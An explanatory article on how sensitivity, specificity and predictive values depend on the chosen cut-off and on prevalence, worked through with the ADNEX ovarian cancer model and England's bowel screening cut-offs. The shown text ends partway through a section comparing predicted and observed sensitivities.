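# Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values at a guideline cut-off, and the risk of applying them at another

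## What do sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values measure?

Sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value (PPV) and negative predictive value (NPV) are four proportions that describe how well a medical test or prediction model separates people who have a condition from people who do not. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. PPV is the share of people who test positive who have the condition, and NPV is the share of people who test negative who do not. All four need a yes-or-no result, but many tests give a number instead, so somebody has to choose the cut-off at which it counts as positive.

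That value is the cut-off, and it is called a guideline cut-off when a clinical guideline ties it to an action such as referral or treatment. British hospitals, for instance, use the Risk of Malignancy Index, a score that combines menopausal status, a blood marker called CA125 and ultrasound findings, to sort women with suspected ovarian cancer. A woman who scores 250 or more goes to a specialist cancer centre, and a woman who scores below 250 stays with the referring hospital. Sundar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic tests for ovarian cancer in premenopausal women with non-specific symptoms (ROCkeTS)*, calculated the score for 672 women. A cut-off of 250 flagged 42 of them, and a cut-off of 200 flagged 52, so the choice of cut-off changed how ten women were classified although their condition was the same. Sensitivity and PPV therefore apply to a particular cut-off and a particular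 group of patients, and a clinician who relies on them at another cut-off or in another group may be misled.

### From a predicted risk to two groups

A prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a person's probability of having a condition now or developing it later. Some models are regression equations with a few inputs, and others are neural networks that analyse a whole electrocardiogram. Sensitivity, specificity and the two predictive values are calculated the same way for all of them. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) show the calculations for the ADNEX model (Assessment of Different Neoplasias in the Adnexa) in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. The adnexa are the ovaries, the fallopian tubes and the tissue around them.

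Gynaecologists use ADNEX to estimate, before any operation, how likely it is that an ovarian mass is malignant. The International Ovarian Tumour Analysis group built the model from the records of 5,909 women who later had surgery at 24 centres in ten countries. It uses three clinical inputs (age, CA125 level and type of hospital) and six from ultrasound, including the diameter of the mass and the proportion of it that is solid (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2024, *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*). A second version leaves out CA125. The model gives a probability for each of five tumour types, one benign and four malignant. The woman's predicted risk of malignancy is the sum of the four malignant probabilities.

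A model usually performs well on the patients whose data were used to build it, so researchers also test it on other patients, which is called external validation. *Comparison of the ADNEX and ROMA risk prediction models* (Landolfo, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on 894 women who were awaiting surgery at five oncology centres and one other hospital between 2015 and 2019. Each diagnosis was based on examining the tissue under a microscope. The tumour was malignant in 434 women, so the prevalence, the share of the tested group with the condition, was 49%.

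Van Calster and colleagues then divided the same 894 women at a predicted risk of 10%, a cut-off that specialists often recommend because missing a cancer does more harm than operating too extensively on a benign tumour. Crossing the two groups with the two diagnoses gives a two-by-two table:

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk 10% or higher (positive) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives | 578 |
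| Predicted risk below 10% (negative) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Each of the four figures is one cell divided by its row or column total. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval, which shows how much the figure could vary by chance, depending on which women entered the study.

| Figure | Formula | ADNEX at 10% | 95% confidence interval |
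|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | true positives / all with the condition | 414 / 434 = 95.4% | 93.4% to 97.4% |
| Specificity | true negatives / all without the condition | 296 / 460 = 64.3% | 60.3% to 68.6% |
| PPV | true positives / all positives | 414 / 578 = 71.6% | 67.9% to 75.3% |
| NPV | true negatives / all negatives | 296 / 316 = 93.7% | 91.1% to 96.4% |

Papers on machine learning often call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision". The quantities are identical.

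### Same numerator, different denominator

Sensitivity and PPV have the same numerator, the 414 true positives, but different denominators. Sensitivity is the proportion of the 434 women with malignant tumours who had a predicted risk of 10% or more, or the probability of a positive result given the disease. PPV is the proportion of the 578 women with a predicted risk of 10% or more whose tumours proved malignant, or the probability of the disease given a positive result.

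People easily confuse sensitivity with the positive predictive value. A woman who learns that her result is positive, and that the test has a sensitivity of 95%, may conclude that she has a 95% chance of cancer. In this group of patients, her chance was 72%. She cannot use the sensitivity directly because it describes women with malignant tumours, and she does not yet know whether she is one of them. Van Calster and colleagues therefore call sensitivity and specificity largely theoretical, and regard the predictive values as more relevant in the clinic. That is fair for a doctor seeing one patient, but a health service that wants to know what share of cancers a referral rule will miss needs the sensitivity, because predictive values do not measure that share.

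A PPV is also an average over everyone who tests positive. At a 10% cut-off, a woman with a predicted risk of 11% and a woman with a predicted risk of 99% both count as positive, and the PPV of 72% describes neither of them well. Barreñada and colleagues similarly criticise earlier reviews of ADNEX for treating the model purely as a positive-or-negative test, which gave an error at a predicted risk of 11% the same weight as an error at 99%.

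The column totals also depend on what counts as having the condition. ADNEX includes borderline tumours, which lie between benign and invasive growths, in its risk of malignancy. Sundar and colleagues used primary invasive ovarian cancer as their main outcome, and ADNEX at 10% had a sensitivity of 89.1% for it. When they counted any cancer, including borderline tumours and cancers that had spread to the ovary from elsewhere, the sensitivity of the same model at the same cut-off dropped to 75.3%, while the specificity hardly changed. A reader therefore needs the definition of the condition along with the percentage.

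### How prevalence fixes the predictive values

Sensitivity and specificity each use one column of the table, so neither depends arithmetically on how many women are in the other column. PPV and NPV each use both columns, so they depend on prevalence. Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a result given the disease into the probability of the disease given that result, gives the exact relationship.

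Write *Se* for sensitivity, *Sp* for specificity and *p* for prevalence. Out of everyone tested, a fraction *Se* × *p* have the condition and test positive. A fraction (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*) do not have it and test positive anyway. PPV is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two, and the same reasoning on the negative side gives NPV:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{Se \times p}{Se \times p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)}$$

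$$\text{NPV} = \frac{Sp \times (1 - p)}{Sp \times (1 - p) + (1 - Se) \times p}$$

Among the 894 women, the proportion with true positive results is 0.954 × 0.485 = 0.463, and the proportion with false positive results is 0.357 × 0.515 = 0.184. The PPV is therefore 0.463 / 0.647, or 72%, the same value as calculated directly from the table. Any two groups with the same sensitivity, specificity and prevalence have the same PPV and NPV.

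If the sensitivity and specificity stay the same but the prevalence falls to 5%, 500 of every 10,000 women have a malignant tumour and 9,500 do not. ADNEX at 10% would flag about 477 of the women with a malignant tumour and miss 23. It would also flag about 3,387 of the women without one and correctly class the other 6,113 as negative. The PPV is then 477 out of 3,864, or 12%, and the NPV is 6,113 out of 6,136, or 99.6%. The lower prevalence alone reduces the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer from more than half to about one in eight.

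The reason is easier to see with odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of malignancy by the positive likelihood ratio, *Se* / (1 − *Sp*), which is about 2.7 for ADNEX at the 10% cut-off. In the original group, the odds before the test were 434 to 460, and a positive result raises them to about 2.5 to 1. At 5% prevalence, the odds start at 1 to 19, and a positive result raises them only to about 1 to 7.

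The NPV of 99.6% is also high mostly because malignancy is rare among these women. Since 95% of them don't have it, a test that called every woman negative would have an NPV of 95%, which ADNEX improves on.

Differences in prevalence this large are common. Among 36 ADNEX validation studies that Barreñada and colleagues considered suitable for pooling, the prevalence of malignancy ranged from 3% to 57%. It can vary nearly as much within one study. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) describes a validation dataset from 17 hospitals in which prevalence ranged from 16% to 72%. By Bayes' rule, with the sensitivity and specificity from the 894 women, the PPV would be 34% in the hospital with the lowest prevalence and 87% in the one with the highest. The NPV would fall from 99% to 84%.

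All of these recalculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed as prevalence changes, which Bayes' rule does not guarantee. Introductory texts commonly make this assumption. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, for example, treats the two figures as stable for practical purposes while acknowledging that study design and population can shift them. However, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found across a large sample of diagnostic studies that higher prevalence was associated with higher sensitivity and lower specificity.

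The study by Sundar and colleagues allows a rough check. Its main cohort was premenopausal women who came to British hospitals with non-specific symptoms and an abnormal blood test or scan, most of them urgently referred by a general practitioner. Of the 617 women with an ADNEX result and a diagnosis that fitted the main outcome, 46 had ovarian cancer, a prevalence of 7.5%. At that prevalence, Bayes' rule with the figures from the 894 surgical patients predicts a PPV of 18% and an NPV of 99.4%. The observed values were 22.4% and 98.8%. The predicted PPV was too low, mostly because specificity was 75% in this cohort rather than the 64% used in the calculation, but it was much closer than the unadjusted 72%. The comparison is loose because the outcome left out borderline tumours and the observed sensitivity of 89.1% rests on only 46 women, with a confidence interval from 76% to 96%.

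### Calibration, the ROC curve and the AUC

Studies of prediction models usually report other measures, which use the predicted risks themselves or run through every possible cut-off at once.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten women with a predicted risk of 10% has a malignant tumour. The crudest check compares the expected and observed totals. The ADNEX risks of the 894 women add up to about 353 expected malignant tumours, but there were 434. Van Calster and colleagues report this as an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.23, which means the model underestimated risk in this group. A calibration plot gives more detail because it plots observed frequency against predicted risk. For ADNEX, the curve lay above the diagonal almost everywhere.

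Good calibration makes a predicted risk believable, but it does not determine what to do about that risk. Whether a risk of one in ten justifies extensive surgery depends on the harm of each kind of mistake, which the calibration plot does not show. A model can also match the observed total without distinguishing between patients. If it gave all 894 women a risk of 49%, its predicted total would be almost exactly right, but it would be of no use for choosing between them.

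Discrimination means telling patients with the disease from those without it, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve displays it. The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible cut-off. ADNEX at 10% is one point on its curve, where sensitivity is 0.954 and one minus specificity is 0.357. Neither axis shows the cut-off, so a reader cannot find the 10% point by looking unless the points are labelled.

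The AUC, the area under that curve, summarises it in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours form 199,640 pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour. ADNEX, with an AUC of 0.911, assigned the higher risk to the woman with the malignant tumour in roughly 182,000 of them.

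The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC, but no woman would then have a predicted risk above 1%, so sensitivity at a 10% cut-off would be zero. In a more realistic example, they recalibrated ADNEX to correct its underestimated risks, which raised the probabilities to match the observed frequencies and kept the women in the same order. The AUC stayed at 0.911. At the same 10% cut-off, sensitivity rose from 95.4% to 98.4% and specificity fell from 64.3% to 41.5%, because many women with benign tumours whose predicted risks had been just below 10% were now above it.

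## How is a clinical cut-off chosen?

Gynaecologists who use a 10% cut-off for ADNEX accept some needlessly extensive operations in order to miss fewer cancers. Decision analysis, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, can be used to work out how many they should accept. Its central quantity is the decision threshold, the probability of disease at which the expected benefit of acting equals the expected harm. For a well-calibrated model, that probability is also the right cut-off. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, credit the first formal analyses of this kind in medicine to Pauker and Kassirer (1975, 1980) and Phelps and Mushlin (1988).

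### From four outcomes to one threshold

A patient may or may not have the disease, and the doctor may or may not treat, so there are four possible outcomes. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the original derivation, which gives each outcome a value, or utility. Write *U*₁ for a treated patient with the disease, *U*₂ for a treated patient without it, *U*₃ for an untreated patient with it and *U*₄ for an untreated patient without it. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected values of the two choices are:

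$$\text{treat: } p\,U_1 + (1-p)\,U_2 \qquad\qquad \text{do not treat: } p\,U_3 + (1-p)\,U_4$$

Treatment benefits a patient who has the disease by *B* = *U*₁ − *U*₃ and harms a patient who does not by *H* = *U*₄ − *U*₂. The two choices are equally good when *pB* = (1 − *p*)*H*. Solving for *p* gives the decision threshold:

$$p_t = \frac{H}{H + B} = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

Treatment has a higher expected value than no treatment only when the probability of disease is above this threshold. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*, so a doctor can set it by judging, for example, that missing a case is about ten times as bad as treating someone needlessly.

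*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through the calculation for ADNEX. It uses costs, expressed as the percentage of women who die or become severely ill, instead of utilities.

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 15 | 5 |
| Do not intervene | 95 | 0 |

The 15 reflects women who do badly even though doctors found the cancer early, and the 5 reflects complications of removing a benign tumour, such as blood clots or bowel obstruction. The 95 reflects the delay after a missed cancer and treatment by a surgeon without specialist training in gynaecological cancer. A true negative is scored 0 because the only procedure is an ultrasound scan. Intervening therefore has a benefit of 95 − 15 = 80 when the tumour is malignant and a harm of 5 when it is benign, so the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about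 6%.

Among 1,000 women who each have a 6% risk of a malignant tumour, 60 have one and 940 do not. Operating on all of them would prevent death or severe illness in 48 women with cancer (80% of 60) and cause it in 47 women without cancer (5% of 940), so the benefit and harm are nearly equal.

The threshold is sensitive to the inputs. It would rise to 11% if the complication rate were 10% instead of 5%, or if the benefit were halved to 40. Wynants and colleagues present their costs as estimates and warn that reliable data of this kind are rare and may not apply in another country or decade.

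### Nine false positives for one true positive

Doctors can also choose a threshold without a table of costs, by deciding how many false positives they would accept to find one true positive. A threshold of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, so it accepts up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each cancer patient who gets the right one. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from different countries produced a range of 5% to 40% for ADNEX. At 5%, a clinician accepts up to 19 false positives per true positive, and at 40% only 1.5. Clinicians who treat the same disease with the same operation therefore differ more than tenfold in how they weigh a false positive against a missed cancer.

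The nine-to-one ratio applies only to women whose risk is right at the cut-off. Among all the women ADNEX flagged at 10% in the external validation, true positives outnumbered false positives by about five to two, because many of these women had risks far above 10%.

The formula also assumes that predicted risks are accurate. ADNEX underestimated risk in that group, so a 10% cut-off corresponded to a higher actual risk than the clinicians who chose it intended. Wynants and colleagues note that when a model is poorly calibrated, the best cut-off depends on prevalence, sensitivity and specificity as well as on how harmful each kind of error is.

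Dominitz and Manski examine the same weakness through regret, which is the probability that a rule picks the worse treatment multiplied by the welfare lost when it does. If the model has the right form and the sample is large, the threshold from the formula reduces regret to zero. If the model has the wrong form, both that threshold and a conventional one, such as one half, can perform badly. But when they assumed that true risk never falls as the predictor rises, a suitably chosen threshold often brought the worst-case regret of a flawed model close to zero.

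The derivation is also a problem for models that predict future events, because it assumes that the value of each outcome does not depend on the probability of disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that this assumption fails when the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. The threshold is then the risk of the event without treatment at which that risk equals the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. Suppose an anticoagulant causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots. It is worth taking if the risk of a clot exceeds 2.5%, or 5% for a patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a clot. Many guidelines label a five-year recurrence risk of 3% or less as low, 15% as intermediate and above 30% as high. Djulbegovic and colleagues found it unclear how these figures were calculated.

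### Why the threshold belongs to the decision

The formula has no term for the model. *B* and *H* describe what happens to patients after the doctor acts, so they change when the action changes. Wynants and colleagues point out that sending a woman for magnetic resonance imaging normally calls for a lower threshold than invasive surgery, because a needless scan does her much less harm. Specialist centres use ADNEX to choose between types of operation, while other hospitals use it to decide on referral, and these two decisions may need different cut-offs.

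The faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which measures blood in a stool sample, is not a prediction model, but its cut-off also differs between groups of people. A committee paper from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England, describes a recommendation that general practitioners use a cut-off of 10 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of faeces to prioritise people with symptoms for urgent investigation. England's screening programme, which tests people without symptoms, has used 120 micrograms per gram. Both groups are tested for the same substance, but a person with symptoms is more likely to have cancer at any given test value.

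Doctors may also be able to order another test before they treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for that situation. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing, and between them the test result should decide. For a harmless test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and the harm of 5 and benefit of 80 from the ovarian example, the thresholds are 1.4% and 33%. The result cannot change what the doctor should do outside that range, because below 1.4% even a positive result leaves the probability of disease under the 6% at which treatment becomes worthwhile, and above 33% even a negative result leaves it over 6%. A test that carries its own risks is worth doing over a narrower range of probabilities.

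*B* and *H* also vary between patients. A frail woman faces more danger from an operation than a healthy woman does, so her threshold should be higher. Dominitz and Manski object that guidelines tend to apply one conventional threshold to everyone. Their examples include an American guideline that recommends considering preventive drugs when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66%.

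### Capacity and cost

A health service may be unable to treat everyone above the decision threshold. One way to allow for this is to give more weight to the harm of a false positive. Wynants and colleagues observe that where waiting lists are long, each person referred needlessly delays someone who needs care. The other way is to fix the number of people the service can see and set the cut-off to match.

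Bowel screening in England follows the second course. The programme posts a FIT kit every two years to people aged 50 to 74 and invites those with a high result for further tests, usually a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a camera). According to Cancer Research UK, the UK National Screening Committee regards 20 micrograms per gram as the best cut-off but recommends moving to it gradually, because colonoscopy and pathology services could not meet the extra demand immediately. In 2026 the programme began to lower its cut-off from 120 to 80 micrograms per gram. Whyte and Sun modelled the change for the government in *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)* (2025). They estimated 36% more positive results a year, 663 more cancers detected and 2,017 more high-risk polyps (growths that may turn into cancer), according to the UK National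 Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026). The rollout will last until March 2028 so that screening centres can recruit staff.

The extra colonoscopies will find cancer roughly a third as often as the existing ones. According to NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026), the new cut-off means 35% more screening colonoscopies but only about 11% more cancers found early. Since the committee would still go down to 20, it evidently considers even lower yields worthwhile. The delay is due to a shortage of people to do the examinations rather than a lack of money, as NHS England expects the change to save £32 million a year once it is complete. A service can also adjust how often it tests people. *Optimizing the design of a repeated fecal immunochemical test bowel cancer screening* compares programmes that need the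 same number of colonoscopies, including a high cut-off with frequent tests and a low cut-off with less frequent ones.

Limited capacity can override the weighing of harms almost entirely. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) describes a method that picks a cut-off by balancing safety, efficiency and equity, subject to a limit on how many people can receive the intervention. Across 9,000 combinations of settings, the limit determined the final cut-off in 80.8%, and the balance of values determined it in the rest. That share depends on how tight the limits were, so it is a poor guide to any particular hospital, but it shows that weighing the harms differently may not change the cut-off at a service that is already full.

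Simply matching the number of positives to the number of places is not always best, however. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, consider 100 people who compete for 20 appointments. Each person asks for an appointment with a probability of 10%, or 60% if an algorithm flags them, and the service allocates places at random among those who ask. The risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the algorithm ranks everyone perfectly. Their figures imply the following results:

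| Share flagged | Expected requests | Expected people with the condition who are seen |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 15 | 9.8 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 14.2 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 14.0 |

Flagging 10% leaves five places empty. Flagging 20% fills them exactly, but eight go to people the algorithm did not flag. Flagging 30% does slightly better, even though it creates more requests than places, because high-risk people make up more of the queue. At 40%, the additional people flagged have lower risks and begin to take places from people at higher risk.

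The differences near the optimum are small in this example, but they were larger when Chan and colleagues used data from eight New York hospitals to simulate an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One physician assistant covered 200 patients and could check between 10 and 100 of them in a shift. Always flagging the top 20% or 40% of patients found up to 40% fewer cases in time than a cut-off that took capacity into account. This result depends on how likely the assistant was to check a flagged or unflagged patient, and those probabilities came from consultation with a clinical collaborator.

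### What statistical rules assume about costs

Many researchers choose a cut-off by searching their data for the value that maximises some measure of accuracy, without discussing the consequences of wrong results. Every such rule still implies a ratio of *B* to *H*.

The simplest rule maximises the number of people correctly classified. It counts a missed cancer and a needless operation as one error each, so *B* equals *H* and the threshold for a calibrated model is 50%. In the ADNEX data that Wynants and colleagues used, the fewest errors occurred at 31%, although another sample might have given a different value. Sensitivity at 31% was 88%, compared with 98% at the cost-based cut-off of 6%, so the rule would miss 12 of every 100 women with cancer instead of two. Specificity was higher, at 85% compared with 61%, but only someone who thinks the two errors are about equally bad would prefer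 the 31% cut-off.

The Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, looks more balanced, but its assumption about benefit and harm is harder to see. Lowering the cut-off just far enough to include one more woman, whose risk is *p*, raises sensitivity by an average of *p* divided by the number of women with the disease, and lowers specificity by an average of (1 − *p*) divided by the number without it. The gain and loss are equal when *p* equals the prevalence. For a calibrated model, maximising the Youden index therefore means using the prevalence as the decision threshold, which implies that *B*/*H* equals (1 − prevalence) / prevalence.

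Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows how far this departs from the usual description of the index. When Youden proposed it in 1950, he wrote that it treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. Smits proves that this holds only at a prevalence of 50%. At 25%, the index counts one missed case as equal to three false positives, and at 75% it counts one false positive as equal to three missed cases. Applied to the groups of women with ovarian masses described earlier, the rule gives these ratios:

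| Group | Prevalence of malignancy | False positives that count as much as one missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Premenopausal women referred to British hospitals | 7.5% | 12.3 |
| Lowest-prevalence hospital of the 17 | 16% | 5.3 |
| The 894 women awaiting surgery | 49% | 1.1 |
| Highest-prevalence hospital of the 17 | 72% | 0.4 |

A missed cancer does not become thirty times less serious because a woman attends a different hospital.

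Smits does see a use for the index. In a screening programme, where the condition is rare and a positive result leads only to a visit to a doctor, it favours sensitivity. Where the condition is common and a positive result leads to an invasive procedure, it favours specificity. A health service may want these preferences, so he objects only to using the index by default. He adds that researchers at an early stage of developing a test don't need a cut-off yet and can report the AUC.

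Requiring a minimum sensitivity, such as 90%, has a similar flaw, even though it sounds like a clinical judgement. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the same requirement can lead to very different decision thresholds, depending on specificity and prevalence. A service could meet its target in two hospitals while accepting three false positives per cancer in one and thirty in the other, without anyone having chosen that difference.

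### Fixed cut-offs and individual risks

Even a carefully derived cut-off discards information. Women with predicted risks of 9.9% and 10.1% are almost identical, but a 10% cut-off assigns them to different operations. Wynants and colleagues prefer to give patients the risk itself where there is time to discuss it. Patients and doctors often value the same outcomes differently, and a patient who knows her risk can apply her own threshold. Wynants and colleagues give the example of couples who have difficulty conceiving. An estimated chance of pregnancy is useful in counselling these couples, even though the models distinguish only moderately well between those who will conceive and those who won't.

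That argument depends on calibration, because a patient who weighs a 10% risk is misled if her real risk is 20%. It also depends on having enough time. Staff in emergency medicine must decide quickly who needs attention, and Wynants and colleagues accept that risk groups tied to set actions work better there. Staff at a screening laboratory that handles thousands of samples cannot discuss each one either. A fixed cut-off also means that two patients with the same result get the same offer, whichever doctor they see, and that managers can predict how many colonoscopies or beds they will need. Expert bodies can still revise the cut-off, as American ones have done in cardiovascular prevention.

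Where a guideline sets a cut-off and the decision is not urgent, a doctor can consider both the cut-off and the patient's preferences. The doctor can tell a woman with a predicted cancer risk of 8% that she is just below the usual 10% cut-off for extensive surgery, and explain what the operation would involve. If she fears a missed cancer more than the complications, she has a good reason to choose surgery anyway.

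## Why do the figures hold only at the cut-off they were computed for?

A woman who applies her own threshold, or a health service that lowers a guideline cut-off, changes how often the test is wrong. Sensitivity, specificity and the two predictive values are calculated from the numbers of people on either side of one cut-off. Moving the cut-off reclassifies everyone whose result lies between the old value and the new one, and the figures for the old cut-off don't show how many people that is.

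### Two overlapping curves and a moving line

Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, illustrate the mechanism with fasting blood sugar in a hypothetical group of people. Those without diabetes average 89.7 milligrams per decilitre, with a standard deviation of 5.0, and those with diabetes average 99.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around the average. In a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. The two bell curves overlap because some people without diabetes have higher blood sugar than some people with it.

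A cut-off is a vertical line through both curves. Sensitivity is the share of the diabetes curve to the right of the line, and specificity is the share of the healthy curve to the left of it. Moving the line from 98 to 93 raises sensitivity from 60% to 81% but lowers specificity from 95% to 77%. No position gives 100% for both.

The effect of moving the cut-off depends on how high each curve is near it. Lowering it from 98 to 93 raises sensitivity by 21 percentage points and reduces specificity by 18 points. Lowering it from 113 to 108 would raise sensitivity by about 9 points and barely reduce specificity, because hardly any healthy people in this example have blood sugar that high.

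Real scores are less tidy. When Van Calster and colleagues plotted the ADNEX risks of the 894 surgical patients, most women with benign tumours had risks close to zero, while the risks of women with malignant tumours were spread over the moderate and high range. Whatever the shape of the curves, though, raising the cut-off can turn a positive result into a negative one but never the reverse. If the person who changes sides has the condition, sensitivity falls. If the person does not have it, specificity rises. Raising the cut-off can therefore never raise sensitivity or lower specificity. (For a test on which low values suggest disease, the directions are reversed.)

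This rule applies within one group of people. It can appear to fail when reviewers combine different studies, as Jones, Gatsonsis and colleagues found in *Quantifying how diagnostic test accuracy depends on threshold in a meta‐analysis* (2019). They took 18 studies of brain natriuretic peptide, a blood marker of heart failure, and averaged the results at each cut-off. The average sensitivity did not fall steadily as the cut-off rose, because different studies contributed to each average.

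### ADNEX at six cut-offs

Wynants and colleagues calculated all four figures for ADNEX at a series of cut-offs in one group of women, 41% of whom had a malignant tumour. The last two columns below convert their percentages into numbers of women.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV | Missed cancers per 1,000 women | False positives per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 64% | 98% | 8 | 230 |
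| 10% | 97% | 70% | 69% | 97% | 12 | 177 |
| 20% | 93% | 80% | 76% | 94% | 29 | 118 |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 80% | 91% | 49 | 89 |
| 41% | 83% | 88% | 83% | 88% | 70 | 71 |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 85% | 85% | 98 | 59 |

The model, the women and their tumours are the same in every row. Only the cut-off differs, and it changes the number of missed cancers twelvefold. All six rows are accurate for ADNEX, so Wynants and colleagues insist that a risk model has no single sensitivity. They add that researchers quite often report a sensitivity without stating the cut-off, so readers cannot tell which row it comes from.

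The number of false positives avoided for each additional missed cancer also varies between the cut-offs in the table. Raising the cut-off from 6% to 10% avoids 53 false positives and misses four more cancers, a ratio of about 13 to one. Raising it from 41% to 50% avoids only 12 false positives and misses 28 more cancers. A clinician who assumed that the first ratio held at higher cut-offs would badly underestimate how many more cancers would be missed.

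### Predicting one cut-off from another

A reader cannot calculate the sensitivity at one cut-off from figures reported at only one other cut-off. *Modelling multiple thresholds in meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy studies* (Steinhauser, Schumacher and Rücker, 2016) explains that specificity gives one point on the curve for people without the condition, and sensitivity gives one point on the curve for people with it. A normal curve has two unknowns, its average and its standard deviation, so many curves pass through any one point.

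Two invented tests show how much this matters. On both, people without the condition score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. People with the condition average 115 on the "narrow" test, with a standard deviation of 5, and 130 on the "wide" test, with a standard deviation of 20.

| Cut-off | Specificity of both tests | Sensitivity of the narrow test | Sensitivity of the wide test |
|---|---|---|---|
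| 100 | 50% | 99.9% | 93% |
| 110 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 120 | 98% | 16% | 69% |

At a cut-off of 110, the tests have the same sensitivity and specificity, so they also have the same PPV and NPV at any given prevalence. A study that reported only this cut-off would give a hospital no reason to prefer either test. If the hospital then used 120, the wide test would find 69 of every 100 people with the condition and the narrow test would find 16.

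An analyst must assume something about the spread to get a definite answer. The simplest assumption is that both groups have the same standard deviation. For the invented tests, this assumption gives a sensitivity of 50% at a cut-off of 120, which is far too high for one test and far too low for the other.

ADNEX can be used to check this against real patients. The 10% row of the table gives a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 70%, from which we can predict the sensitivity at the cut-off where specificity reaches 90%. Wynants and colleagues report the figures needed for this calculation but do not make it themselves. All distances are in standard deviations, on a scale that makes both curves normal.

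1. In a normal curve, 70% of values lie below a point 0.524 standard deviations above the average. The 10% cut-off is therefore 0.524 above the average for benign tumours.
2. Similarly, 97% of values lie above a point 1.881 standard deviations below the average. The same cut-off is therefore 1.881 below the average for malignant tumours.
3. The two averages are 0.524 + 1.881 = 2.405 apart.
4. A specificity of 90% puts the new cut-off 1.282 above the average for benign tumours, which is 2.405 − 1.282 = 1.123 below the average for malignant ones.
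5. In a normal curve, 87% of values lie above that point, so the predicted sensitivity is 87%.

At a cut-off of 50%, the observed specificity is 90% and the sensitivity is 76%. The calculation predicts that ADNEX will miss 13 of every 100 malignant tumours, but it missed 24. Rounding in the 10% row could shift the prediction by only about two percentage points in either direction.

If the two groups had the same spread, the calculated distance between their averages would be the same at every cut-off. It is 2.4 at the 10% cut-off but 2.0 at the 50% cut-off. Psychologists call this distance *d′* and use it to measure accuracy. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* warns against calculating it from a single point when the spreads differ, because it then changes with the cut-off as well as with accuracy. According to the paper, this mistake has led to substantial errors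 in interpreting memory experiments.

Unequal spreads are common. In *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, Swets (1986) redrew ROC curves from psychology experiments and several practical fields of diagnosis, with both axes in standard deviations. Straight lines fitted the redrawn curves well, but the slopes varied. The slope is the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations, so it would always be 1 if the groups had equal spread. In *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, Shiu and Gatsonis (2008) estimated this ratio for several tests. For a scan that looks for breast cancer in the lymph nodes, the standard deviation was 1.7 times as large in women whose nodes contained cancer as in those whose nodes did not. Among three radiologists reading mammograms, the ratio ranged from 0.92 to 1.93.

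#### When the shortcut works

The equal-spread assumption does sometimes give good answers. Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer*, tested ADNEX and the Risk of Malignancy Index on 4,905 women, including many whose doctors monitored the mass instead of removing it. They reported each model's performance at a usual cut-off and also its sensitivity when specificity was fixed at 90%. *Evaluation of adnexal masses with ultrasonographic parameters and magnetic resonance imaging* gives ADNEX results at cut-offs of 10%, 42% and 99%. Applying the same five steps to these studies produces the following predictions:

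| Model and group | Known sensitivity and specificity | Specificity at the new cut-off | Predicted sensitivity | Observed sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNEX, women in the table of six cut-offs | 97% and 70% | 90% | 87% | 76% |
| ADNEX, 4,905 women | 91% and 85% | 90% | 86% | 86.5% |
| Risk of Malignancy Index, 4,905 women | 60% and 95% | 90% | 73% | 70% |
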